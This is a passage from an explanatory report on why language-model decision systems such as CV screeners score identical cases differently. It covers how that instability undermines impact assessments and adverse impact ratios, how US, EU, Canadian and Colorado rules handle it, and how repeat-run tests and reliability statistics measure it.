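# Unstable language model decisions and the validity of impact assessments

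## What an impact assessment claims and how unstable decisions affect it

An impact assessment is a documented study of the effects that a decision system has, or may have, on people. The term covers both risk assessments written before a system goes live and bias audits of systems already in use, and in some places the law requires one. Many of these systems now run on language models, which are programs that learn from large bodies of text to predict which words come next. Organisations use them to screen job applicants, settle complaints and sort cases. Unlike a points formula, a language model may score the same case differently from one run to the next, which makes its effects harder to assess.

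An employer's software scores each CV out of ten and rejects anyone below 6. An applicant for a post as legal officer scores 7.2, which earns an interview. The same CV, submitted again unchanged for the same post, scores 5.5. This applicant is invented, but the spread of scores is real. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, which reports tests of two recruitment platforms in early 2026, records scores from 5.5 to 7.23 for one CV on one of them. If the employer had been assessing the software that week, the assessment would have included whichever score happened to come up.

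A decision is unstable if it changes when nothing relevant to the case has changed. To the applicant, such a decision is arbitrary, because getting an interview depends on chance or on a detail unrelated to the job.

### From case text to decision

A language model produces text, and turning that text into a decision takes several more steps. An assessor has to test the whole system, including those steps. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) describes three such systems for consumer complaints in enough detail to follow a case through them.

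The case text here is a customer's account of a dispute with a financial firm, taken from a public database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The developer adds instructions, known as a prompt. Priest's prompt defines three possible remedies and gives the share of past complaints that ended in each: no action (about 66 per cent), action without money (about 31 per cent) and a payment (about 3 per cent). Those shares reflect what firms reported doing, which may differ from what the complainants deserved. A developer who left the shares out would have a different decision system, even with the same model.

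The model reads the instructions and the case together and writes its answer one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word. A setting called temperature controls how randomly it picks one, and at zero it always picks the most likely. Ordinary software then parses the answer, turning it into a value the organisation can act on, such as a label or a score. Parsing is simple when the model has to answer in a fixed format, as it does in Priest's two text-writing systems. When the model can answer freely, someone has to decide which value an answer like "probably a small refund" should become.

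Priest's third system, Jev, is what its provider calls a System One decision model. It returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The organisation then needs a rule for acting on the probabilities, and different rules can produce different decisions from the same output. Suppose Jev gives a complaint 0.50 for no action, 0.30 for action without money and 0.20 for a payment. A rule that picks the most likely answer would result in no action, while a rule that pays whenever the payment probability is at least 0.15 would result in a payment. On one set of complaints in Priest's data, picking the most likely answer led to payments in 6.6% of cases, and a threshold that Priest set to match another model's payout rate led to payments in 8.6%.

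Errors can still occur after the software applies the threshold. Privacy International set a cut-off of 6 on one platform and found that two applications with a score of 2.83 went to the reject folder while others with the same score did not, perhaps because of a technical fault. A recruiter may also overrule the software or leave its decision in place. An assessor who tests only the model, or only the score, therefore misses later steps that can change the outcome. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper about auditing in the Global South, warns that "a system is not yet an impact" and argues that the most informative measure is usually what happened to the people affected.

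### The inference from the tested system to the deployed one

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts that Reisman and colleagues proposed the algorithmic impact assessment in 2018, modeling it on environmental assessment. It was meant to be done before deployment, so it was a forecast. A bias audit examines past decisions, but people mostly read it as a forecast too. For example, an employer reads last year's audit to learn whether it may keep using the software.

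The evidence in an impact assessment is always narrower than the claim. An assessor runs a sample of cases through the system in one week and draws conclusions about how it will affect other people in later months. This inference works only if the system in use then makes decisions the same way the tested one did.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) offers a way to check this assumption piece by piece. It starts from a view long established in educational measurement, that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of a result rather than to the test itself. To carry a result from one setting to another, an assessor needs five things to match, or separate evidence to cover any that don't. A hypothetical CV screener shows how quickly they can stop matching.

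| What has to match | In the assessment | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | March version of the model, original instructions, cut-off of 6 | August version, one line added to the instructions, cut-off of 6 |
| Population | 500 CVs from last year's applicants | This year's applicants, more of whom write with AI help |
| Conditions | One run per CV, all in one afternoon | One run per CV, spread over several months |
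| Outcome | The model's score | An invitation, after a recruiter has looked at the score |
| Period | March | September to December |

People overlook these gaps because a developer tests "the model", an employer uses "the model", and readers infer from the shared name that the two are the same. Reynolds describes a case where a similar inference failed. Vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucination (invented content) based on how they had built them, but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

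A bigger test wouldn't fix this, for a reason Reynolds takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the description "green", but it also fits "green if first examined before a certain date, and otherwise blue". The two descriptions differ only for emeralds nobody has examined yet, so the observations so far can't show which is right. Now suppose 500 CVs go through the screener and men and women pass at equal rates. The result fits both "this system passes men and women equally" and "this system passes men and women equally when the instructions list the criteria in this order". Equal pass rates for another 5,000 CVs under the same instructions would also fit both. Deliberate variation, one of the kinds of evidence Reynolds lists, can distinguish between them. The assessor changes the feature that might affect the result, keeps everything else the same, and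 checks whether the result holds.

The makers of Talenteria, one of the platforms Privacy International tested, responded that they had since moved from a GPT-4-generation model to GPT-5 and revised the scoring logic, so some of the results "may not reflect the current product". This is a fair reply, but if the update makes a bad result out of date, it also makes any earlier clean audit out of date.

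*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends reading a single study as informative about one specific configuration. This is sound advice, but the reader of an impact assessment also wants to know about next month's applicants. Applying the study's results to them requires records of what the deployed system actually was. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about automated driving, where the choice of what to log limits what anyone can conclude afterwards. An employer that keeps a CV screener's decisions but not its model version or scores will struggle to show that the deployed system was the tested one.

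### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Many assessments express their claim about groups as an adverse impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The ratio reflects the legal idea of disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent.

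Say 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply, and the system passes 30 from A and 20 from B. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the adverse impact ratio for B is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, a US screening convention, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign, so this result would draw attention.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, and its partner agencies call the four-fifths threshold for the ratio of selection rates a "rule of thumb" in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*. A ratio above 0.80 may still count against an employer if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and a ratio below 0.80 may mean little if the numbers are small. In the agencies' example, 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants are hired, so the rates are 20% and 15% and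 the ratio is 0.75. If one of those jobs had gone to a Black applicant instead of a white applicant, the Black rate would be 20% and the white rate 18.75%, so white applicants would have the lower rate. The agencies had ordinary chance in mind, but a model that decides one or two cases differently on a second run can produce the same swing from the same applicants.

For employers with too few decisions to judge, the underlying regulation from the EEOC (2024) allows evidence from a procedure "used in the same manner in similar circumstances elsewhere". It is easy to establish that a paper test with an answer key was used in the same manner, but this is in doubt for a language model.

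*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) objects to treating the ratio as the legal concept of disparate impact. US courts give more weight to significance tests, and a finding also depends on which population makes a fair comparison and on whether the employer can justify the practice. The paper adds that the ratio changes if one counts rejections instead of selections. In the example above, 70% of group A and 80% of group B fail. Dividing the smaller rate by the larger gives 0.88 for the same 200 decisions, which is above the 0.8 threshold.

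The rule's official standing in the US is also uncertain. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional, and a proposal to rescind the hiring guidelines has gone to the White House, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that an EEOC agenda projected the change for January 2027 and did not alter other agencies' use of the guidelines. Whether or not the guidelines are rescinded, the rule's calculation remains sensitive to a few changed decisions.

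### Four sources of instability

A model can reach different decisions on the same case in repeated runs because it picks its words partly at random, or because the computation behind it varies slightly. The decision can also change when someone rephrases the case or the instructions while keeping every fact, or presents the same options or candidates in a different order. Decisions can also change when the provider replaces or adjusts the model between one case and the next.

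A snapshot is a dated model version that the provider means to keep fixed, while an alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer version. An organisation that calls a model by its alias may therefore end up using a different model without doing anything. A silent update is a change to the model or its surroundings that nobody tells the users or assessors about. The usual defence is version pinning, which means keeping the model and everything around it at a recorded version.

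The basic measure of instability is the flip rate, the share of cases whose decision differs between two runs or presentations that should agree. It is easy to confuse with the noise rate, the chance that one run departs from the decision a noise-free version of the system would give. For a yes-or-no decision with noise rate *e* and independent noise in each run, two runs disagree when exactly one of them departs from the noise-free decision, which happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). The flip rate is therefore nearly twice the noise rate when *e* is small. For example, a noise rate of 5% gives a flip rate of 9.5%.

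### Stability and correctness

A system can have a flip rate of zero and still make bad decisions. One that answers "no action" to every complaint is useless, even though it never flips and shows no gap between groups. Priest checks for this problem by changing the facts in complaints, for instance by adding a documented bank error with a dollar loss, and testing whether the remedy changes too.

Consistent errors can also make a system look reliable. Privacy International submitted a ChatGPT-written CV for a technologist post, with placeholder text where the degree should have been. It scored 4.57 every time but one, when it scored 4.4. The human-written CV for the same post, which had a real education section, scored between 1.9 and 3.3. A test of consistency alone would have rated the system's scoring of the worse CV more highly.

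When yes-or-no cases each have one right answer, instability sets a lower limit on the error rate, because if two runs disagree, one of them is wrong. A flip rate of 10% therefore means that at least 5% of the decisions, averaged over the two runs, are wrong. The actual figure may be far higher, because runs that agree may both be wrong. Many hiring decisions have no single right answer, and a borderline applicant could reasonably be accepted or rejected. The objection in those cases is unequal treatment, because two people with the same file got different outcomes and no one can give either of them a reason.

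An assessor of an unstable system therefore needs to know whether the group-level figure, such as the adverse impact ratio, can be trusted, and whether one person can trust the decision they received. Priest measures the two separately because shifts in opposite directions cancel out in a gap between groups, while every disagreement about an individual adds to the total.

The stability of individual decisions can differ widely from the stability of the selection ratio, as the earlier example of 200 applicants shows. Suppose that, in each group, a second run rejects ten people whom the first run passed and passes ten whom it rejected. The selection rates are still 30% and 20%, and the ratio is still 0.67, but 40 people have a different result. If the second run instead changes only four decisions, all from rejection to acceptance in group B, that group's rate rises to 24%. The ratio then reaches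 0.80 and the warning sign disappears, although 98% of applicants got the same result as before.

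## Which assessments are required and whether they ask about stability

Laws on automated decisions mostly require an organisation to report figures for groups or to document risks. Hardly any address whether the same person would get the same decision twice. Among the regimes below, as they stand in December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has the clearest binding wording on consistent performance, but its duties for hiring and credit systems don't start until December 2027. None of the regimes sets a maximum flip rate or requires an assessor to run a case more than once.

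### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers employers and employment agencies that use an automated tool to screen job candidates or employees up for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results.

The city's rules require the auditor of a tool that selects people to calculate an adverse impact ratio from the selection rates for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaching it, though a plaintiff suing under another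 law might find the figure useful.

Auditors normally work from historical data from real use. A screening tool usually scores each applicant once, so the audit contains one result per person, even though the tool might have scored the same person differently on another run. An employer that has never used the tool can rely on an audit of other employers' data, but those employers may have used different instructions, cut-offs and model versions. The published summary must explain where the data came from, but it doesn't have to list the model versions.

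The law requires a new audit every year, and nothing else triggers one. It doesn't define when an updated tool becomes a different tool, so a vendor could replace the underlying model the day after the audit and its customers could plausibly rely on the old result for the rest of the year. Talenteria's move to GPT-5, for example, would not clearly have required a new audit.

Many employers may not need an audit. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that treats the score as one of several equally weighted factors is not covered, even if the score often determines the outcome.

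### California's risk assessments and employment rules

California has two sets of rules. The state's privacy agency wrote one, which has been in force since January 2026 and applies to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act. These businesses must write a risk assessment before they use automated technology for a significant decision about lending, housing, education, employment or health care. The requirement applies only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

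The assessment must describe the system's logic and the limits of that logic, how the business will use the output, the possible harm to consumers (including unlawful discrimination), and the safeguards. The rules don't require selection rates or any particular test. The business must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. The first assessment is due by the end of 2027 for uses that began before 2026 and continue.

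A change is material if it creates a new harm, makes a known harm larger or more likely, or weakens a safeguard. This definition is sensible, but a business can only tell whether a new model version makes a harm more likely by testing it. Without testing, the business has no sign of a material change and so no apparent reason to reassess.

The state's Civil Rights Council wrote the other set, which has applied to employers since October 2025. These rules don't require an assessment, but they make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. They list the "quality, efficacy, recency, and scope" of the testing among the relevant factors. Employers must also keep data from their automated decision systems for four years.

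This wording may give employers a stronger reason to test for stability than the privacy rules do. A plaintiff could argue that a test was poor in quality because it ran each CV only once, or that it was no longer recent because the model had since been updated. A court wouldn't have to agree, but the employer would have to defend how it tested.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, and fewer on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Both sets of duties are heaviest for "high-risk" systems, which include software for filtering job applications, judging creditworthiness and deciding on essential public benefits. Systems that settle ordinary consumer complaints, like the ones Priest tested, would probably fall outside this category.

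Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The words "in those respects" could be read as requiring a consistent level of accuracy, but not consistent decisions about each person. Suppose a screener decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 wrong on every run, but a different 100 each time. Its accuracy is consistently 90%, yet 200 people get a different decision on the second run, because the first 100 errors are corrected and 100 other applicants get a wrong decision.

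Other parts of the Act count against this reading. Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within them. Article 9 requires testing to ensure that systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose", using metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider defines beforehand. Together, these provisions make it hard for a provider to justify ignoring instability. But the provider still chooses the metric, which could be a flip rate or just average accuracy. For hiring systems, the provider also carries out its own conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market.

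Article 27 adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must complete before first use. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that screens CVs doesn't have to do one. The deployer describes how and how often it will use the system, who might be affected, the risks to them, the human oversight, and what it will do if something goes wrong. It doesn't have to run the system to complete the assessment. The deployer must update the assessment if any of this information changes or goes out of date.

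A provider must carry out a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A change qualifies if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. A provider that expects to move to newer models can therefore describe those moves in its original assessment and argue that they are not substantial modifications. This argument would be stronger the more specific the plan is. A plan that names the tests a new version must pass is much stronger than "We will update the model from time to time".

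Most of these requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). The duties for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, were due to apply in August 2026 and will now apply from December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they will apply from August 2, 2028.

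### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use a system to make administrative decisions about people or to help officials make them. A department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before the system goes live, and publish the result. The directive does not cover private employers.

The assessment is a questionnaire. Answers about the system and the decision add up to a risk score, and answers about consultation, data quality and safeguards add up to a mitigation score. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of the maximum, the department subtracts 15% from the risk score. The final score puts the system at one of four impact levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements for peer review, human involvement and explanation.

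The directive's stated objective includes more "consistent" decisions, but the questionnaire has no measure of consistency. Its questions on safeguards cover whether the audit trail identifies the system version used for each decision, which would help a later investigation but doesn't show how often a decision would change on a second run. Under a separate requirement, departments must test their data and models for unintended bias and other factors that may unfairly affect outcomes. Instability fits that description well, but a department could complete the process without considering it.

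Departments must review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. A department could conclude that a new model version doing the same job changes neither.

### Colorado's withdrawn requirement

Colorado's 2024 AI act would have set a stronger rule, requiring deployers of high-risk systems to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification. The legislature delayed the act and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. The 2024 act was due to start on June 30, so it will never take effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The new law drops the impact assessments and risk management duties in favour of notices and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

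The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), defines a material update as a change that a developer "knows or reasonably should know is likely to materially affect" the system's outputs or performance in a way relevant to its intended use. This includes new versions and changes to model parameters or default settings. Because the definition covers outputs as well as performance, it should apply to an update that leaves average accuracy unchanged but alters many individual decisions.

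A developer must tell deployers about a material update "within a reasonable time", which could be after the update has started to affect people. Deployers then have no duty to test anything. Developers must keep version identifiers and changelogs for three years. The bill lists these only as records that deployers "may" need to keep.

The law has another gap when the update comes from the company that supplies the underlying language model. A developer must give notice only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed its technology for use in consequential decisions. This clearly covers the maker of a CV screener, but it may not cover a company that sells general access to a language model. Such a company could point an alias at a newer model without having to notify the employer or the screener's maker under this law.

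Someone who receives an adverse decision can request the system's version number, if it has one, and a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". They can have wrong facts corrected, but not scores or predictions. If an applicant's CV scored 7.2 and the same CV later scored 5.5, there would be no factual error to correct, so human review would be the only useful remedy.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules by then. The Colorado Department of Law (2026) filed proposed rules on August 11, issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. The revised draft keeps the January date, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), which the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, submitted for the hearing. The Chamber wants at least twelve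 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

Enforcement may start later than January because of a lawsuit. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act, and the court ordered the attorney general not to act on violations until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Davis Wright Tremaine quote the order, which also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session, and therefore SB 26-189. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), a report on the news site Auton AI News, still described enforcement as suspended in early October. An organisation in Colorado should check the court docket, but it would be unwise to treat the suspension as permission, since the order delays enforcement without repealing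 the law.

Colorado still has one duty to assess. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* require a data protection assessment before a business profiles people in ways that carry certain foreseeable risks, such as unfair treatment. For profiling used to make significant decisions, the rules also require the business to update the assessment every year and evaluate fairness and disparate impact again. But the rules don't cover job applicants, because the privacy act excludes them from its definition of a consumer.

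### Federal disparate-impact law and the four-fifths rule

In the US, a single-run audit may also have to withstand challenge in a discrimination case. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and since 1991 its text has set out three steps for a disparate-impact claim. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less impact.

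The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, and not from the statute. It therefore depends on agencies being willing to use it, and since 2025 they have been abandoning disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases the lowest priority, and that September the EEOC moved to close its pending charges that rested only on disparate impact.

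The legal argument for going further is in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a June opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law. The opinion objects that the Guidelines make employers liable for unequal results whatever their intent, which in its view pushes them to decide by race. On its reading, the law should presume that a selection procedure relates to the job, and an employer is liable only if the procedure is arbitrary or irrational and has no believable link to the work.

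Former federal equal-employment officials replied that decades of Supreme Court decisions support enforcing the statute as written. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that they also objected to the opinion because it relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts.

It is unclear whether an unstable screener would pass the office's test. A screener that gives the same CV two different results is arbitrary in the everyday sense, but an employer could still show a plausible link to the job if the scores track qualifications on average. The opinion also emphasises that a plaintiff must prove the specific practice caused the disparity. Instability makes this harder, because a plaintiff who reruns the applications might find a different disparity. The problem would be worse for both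 sides if the employer kept no record of the version it used.

Several agencies have already changed their rules:

- The federal personnel office, OPM (2026), removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations, which govern federal jobs. The change took effect on July 31, and the law firm NT Lakis expects it to have little practical effect on private employers, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026).
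- In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ended its disparate-impact test on July 21, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes.
- The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact standard for schools in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The housing department has proposed removing its own regulation and leaving the standard to the courts, as Spencer Fane's *HUD Moves to Dismantle Its Disparate Impact Framework* (2026) reports.

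For private employers, the Guidelines matter most. The EEOC's regulatory agenda includes a plan to rescind them, but an agenda is only a statement of intent (Ogletree Deakins, 2026). The Guidelines keep their formal status until a final rule takes effect.

Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the main federal text on the repeatability of hiring tests. When a procedure has an adverse impact, the Guidelines call for the employer to validate it, that is, to show that it is related to the job. For tests justified by their content, such as a typing test for a typist, they recommend estimating the test's reliability wherever feasible. In educational and employment testing, reliability is how far a result would hold up if the test were repeated. The Office of Legal Counsel's list of validation requirements it considers excessive includes one on adjusting statistics for imperfect reliability.

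Workers can still bring Title VII disparate-impact claims themselves after filing a charge with the EEOC and receiving a notice of the right to sue, even if the agency does not pursue the case. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly left untouched disparate-impact claims under the separate age discrimination statute. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed such an age claim about automated screening to proceed as a collective action in May 2025.

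State law is also unaffected. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) makes this point about credit and names New Jersey as a state that recognises disparate impact. Mortgage lenders also still face disparate impact claims under the federal Fair Housing Act. In Colorado, SB 26-189 keeps developers and deployers liable under the state's anti-discrimination laws and divides fault between them. California's employment regulations adopted the Uniform Guidelines by reference long ago, and a federal rescission doesn't repeal a state regulation.

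An assessor should therefore still report the adverse impact ratio where a law or a likely claim makes it relevant, although the 0.80 threshold now has less federal backing than at any time since 1978.

### Where a single run would be enough

| Regime | Who assesses | What is due, and when | What change triggers a new assessment | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Independent auditor | Impact ratios, within the year before use | None named | No requirement |
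| California privacy rules | Business using the system | Risk assessment before use, review every three years | Material change, update within 45 days | No requirement |
| California employment rules | No duty to assess | Testing counts as evidence in a lawsuit | None, but recency counts | Quality of testing counts |
| EU AI Act, providers | Provider | Testing and conformity assessment before sale or use, from December 2027 for listed uses | Substantial modification | Consistent performance, no set measure |
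| EU AI Act, some deployers | Public bodies, public services, some lenders and insurers | Rights assessment before first use, from December 2027 | A described element changes or goes out of date | No requirement |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Published questionnaire before launch, then scheduled reviews | Change in functionality or scope | A stated aim, no measure |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No duty to assess | Notices and records, from January 2027 | Material update triggers a notice only | No requirement |
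| US Uniform Guidelines | Employer | Yearly check for adverse impact, validation if there is one | No fixed trigger | Reliability estimates for some tests |

An employer's screener might give the same CV 7.2 on one run and 5.5 on the next. In New York, the auditor would complete the audit using whichever score the employer had recorded. Under California's privacy rules, the employer could comply with a written account of the system's logic and risks that omitted the second score, unless someone had already recognised the variation as a source of harm. A Canadian department with a similar system could answer every assessment question without finding out that the score changes. In all three cases, the assessor can comply without evidence of how often decisions change.

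The European provider has less discretion because it must test for consistent performance. It could still pass by running each case only once if it chose average accuracy as its metric and no authority objected. A deployer can close this gap with a contract that requires the provider to report a flip rate for repeated runs and to repeat the measurement before each model change. No regulator has to act first, and the same clause would work for an employer in New York or Colorado.

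## Running the same case again

The simplest test of stability, and the easiest to write into a contract, is to submit the same case several times and compare the results. The case and the instructions stay the same, so any difference comes from the system itself. The strongest models of late 2026 rarely change their answers to easy questions. Smaller models often do, and a system that looks stable on average can still give different answers to a borderline case.

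### Comparing decisions

An assessor fixes the case text, instructions, settings, model version and cut-off, then runs each case through the whole system *K* times. Each run needs a fresh session so earlier answers can't influence later ones. The assessor records the decision, any score, and the model version that answered, because an update halfway through would otherwise look like random variation.

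Two figures summarise the decisions. The first, the flip rate, is the share of pairs of runs of the same case that disagree, averaged over all cases. If *c* of a case's *K* runs favour the applicant, the share for that case is 2*c*(*K* − *c*) ÷ [*K*(*K* − 1)]. For example, a CV that gets an interview in four runs out of five has 4 disagreeing pairs out of 10, or 40%. The second figure is the share of cases with any disagreement between runs.

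Suppose a screener assesses 100 CVs five times each. Ninety get the same decision every time, six split 4–1, and four split 3–2. The flip rate is (6 × 40% + 4 × 60%) ÷ 100, or 4.8%, while 10% of the CVs show some disagreement.

The gap between the flip rate and the share of cases with any disagreement widens with more runs. If a system rejects a certain CV on 5% of runs, two runs disagree about it 9.5% of the time, but a set of 20 runs contains a disagreement 64% of the time. The share therefore means little unless the assessor also gives the number of runs. Extra runs make the flip rate more precise without pushing it up.

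The comparison should use the parsed decision, since wording varies much more than decisions do. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran benchmark questions ten times at temperature zero on models that are now old. GPT-4o gave identical text all ten times for only 4.6% of the professional accounting questions, but the same answer for 66.7%. Longer outputs tended to be less stable, which matters for systems that write out their reasoning before deciding.

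### Comparing scores

Scores carry more information than decisions. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a statistic from psychological testing, summarises how well scores repeat. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between cases rather than between runs of the same case. It is 1 if every CV gets the same score each time, and close to 0 if one CV's scores vary as much as the scores of different CVs. A common version, ICC(2,1), also counts it as disagreement when one run scores every CV a few points lower.

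The standard error of measurement (SEM) turns this into points on the scoring scale:

SEM = SD × √(1 − ICC)

SD is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread. With an SD of 10 points and an ICC of 0.84, the SEM is 10 × √0.16, or 4 points. This is the typical distance between a CV's score from one run and its average score over many runs.

Four points may sound small, but it matters a great deal near a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 60 and the variation follows a bell curve:

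| CV's average score over many runs | Chance of rejection on one run | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 50% |
| 62 | 31% | 43% |
| 64 | 16% | 27% |
| 68 | 2% | 4% |

If scores average 60 and the employer interviews everyone who reaches 70, about 16% of applicants get an interview. With an ICC of 0.84, about a third of them would miss the cut-off on a second run, and others would take their places. Yet the usual scale rates an ICC between 0.75 and 0.90 as "good" and anything higher as "excellent".

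The ICC also depends on who applied. In this example, real differences between CVs account for 84 units of variance and noise for 16. If next year's applicants are more alike, and real differences account for only 25 units, the ICC falls to 25 ÷ 41, or 0.61. The screener is as noisy as before, so its SEM is still 4. An employer with a fixed cut-off should therefore pay more attention to the SEM.

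*Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025), a résumé audit, shows that a chatbot can have a higher intraclass correlation (ICC) than another and also a larger standard error of measurement (SEM). Webster had 13 versions of consumer chatbots from mid-2025, all now old, rate three fictitious résumés under 18 different names, three times each, on a scale of 1 to 100. Ten of the 13 had an ICC of at least 0.75. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ICC of 0.95 and an SEM of 6.5 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 had an ICC of 0.68 and an SEM of 3.6 points. Webster had designed the résumés as a strong, a middling and a weak match for their jobs, and such differences raise the ICC. A real shortlist, where many candidates are similar, would probably produce lower ICCs.

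Grok 3 had the lowest ICC, 0.08, for a different reason. It gave the nameless version of all three résumés a 92 on every run, so there was almost no difference between cases for a second run to reproduce. Someone who saw only the ICC would conclude that its scores varied a lot between runs.

Some of the variation was not random. In 13 of 39 combinations of chatbot and job, the scores changed significantly between the three rounds of testing, by as much as 9 points. An assessor who does every run in one afternoon could miss such changes.

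### Identical CVs on recruitment platforms

Privacy International ran its early-2026 tests this way on Talenteria and a second recruitment platform, Manatal. Two staff members acted as candidates, one for a legal officer post and one for a technologist post. According to the organization's *Technical Annex*, the testers created ten identical listings for each role on each platform, and the candidate for that role sent the same CV once to each.

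On Talenteria, this produced the scores mentioned earlier, which ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10 for the legal officer and from 1.9 to 3.3 for the technologist. The listings had different numbers in their titles, which a strict repeat-run test would avoid, but scores also varied when all ten applications went to a single listing. Manatal, which gives percentages, scored eight of the ten technologist applications at 28%, but it gave a ChatGPT-written CV for the same role both 55% and 78%.

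The testers then set Talenteria to reject anyone below 6 and send scores from 6 to 9 to interview. Two of the ten legal officer applications scored below 6. If the platform had applied the cut-off correctly, it would have rejected those two and passed the other eight, giving a flip rate of 36% for one unchanged CV. Instead, it left both uncategorised, along with an application that scored 7. All ten technologist applications scored below 6, but the platform put only two in the reject folder. An assessor who looked only at the folders would not have seen how the scores varied.

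Talenteria also offers video interviews with an AI interviewer. The two candidates repeated scripted answers over 16 sessions, and the legal officer's scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. This comparison is less controlled, because the interviewer sometimes froze or asked a question twice.

These results prove that the platforms could give the same CV different scores, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. The testers used free trials, Manatal described its AI features as a beta version, and Talenteria has since changed its model. The test also covered only two candidates. Even for the legal officer's CV, two low scores out of ten are compatible with a true rejection rate of about 3% to 56%.

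Running one résumé many times shows more precisely how much its score varies. HackerRank, a company that sells coding tests to employers, published the code of a résumé screener. In *HackerRank open sourced its ATS*, the blogger Kinsky (2026) tried it on his own résumé, using the default model, a small one that ran on his own machine. His scores ranged from 66 to 99 over 100 runs at a temperature of 0.1, and with a cut-off of 85 he would have failed 65% of the time. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap 2026 model, the range narrowed to 48–64 over 50 runs, but with a cut-off of 60 he would still have failed 28% of the time.

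Most of the variation in the score came from marks that required judgement, such as the quality of his projects. Technical skills, which the screener could check against a list, got 8 out of 10 in 98 of the 100 runs. Gemini gave his work experience full marks every time, but it also gave full marks for work experience to an old résumé with a single internship, so that part of the score was stable but not useful.

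### Why identical inputs give different outputs

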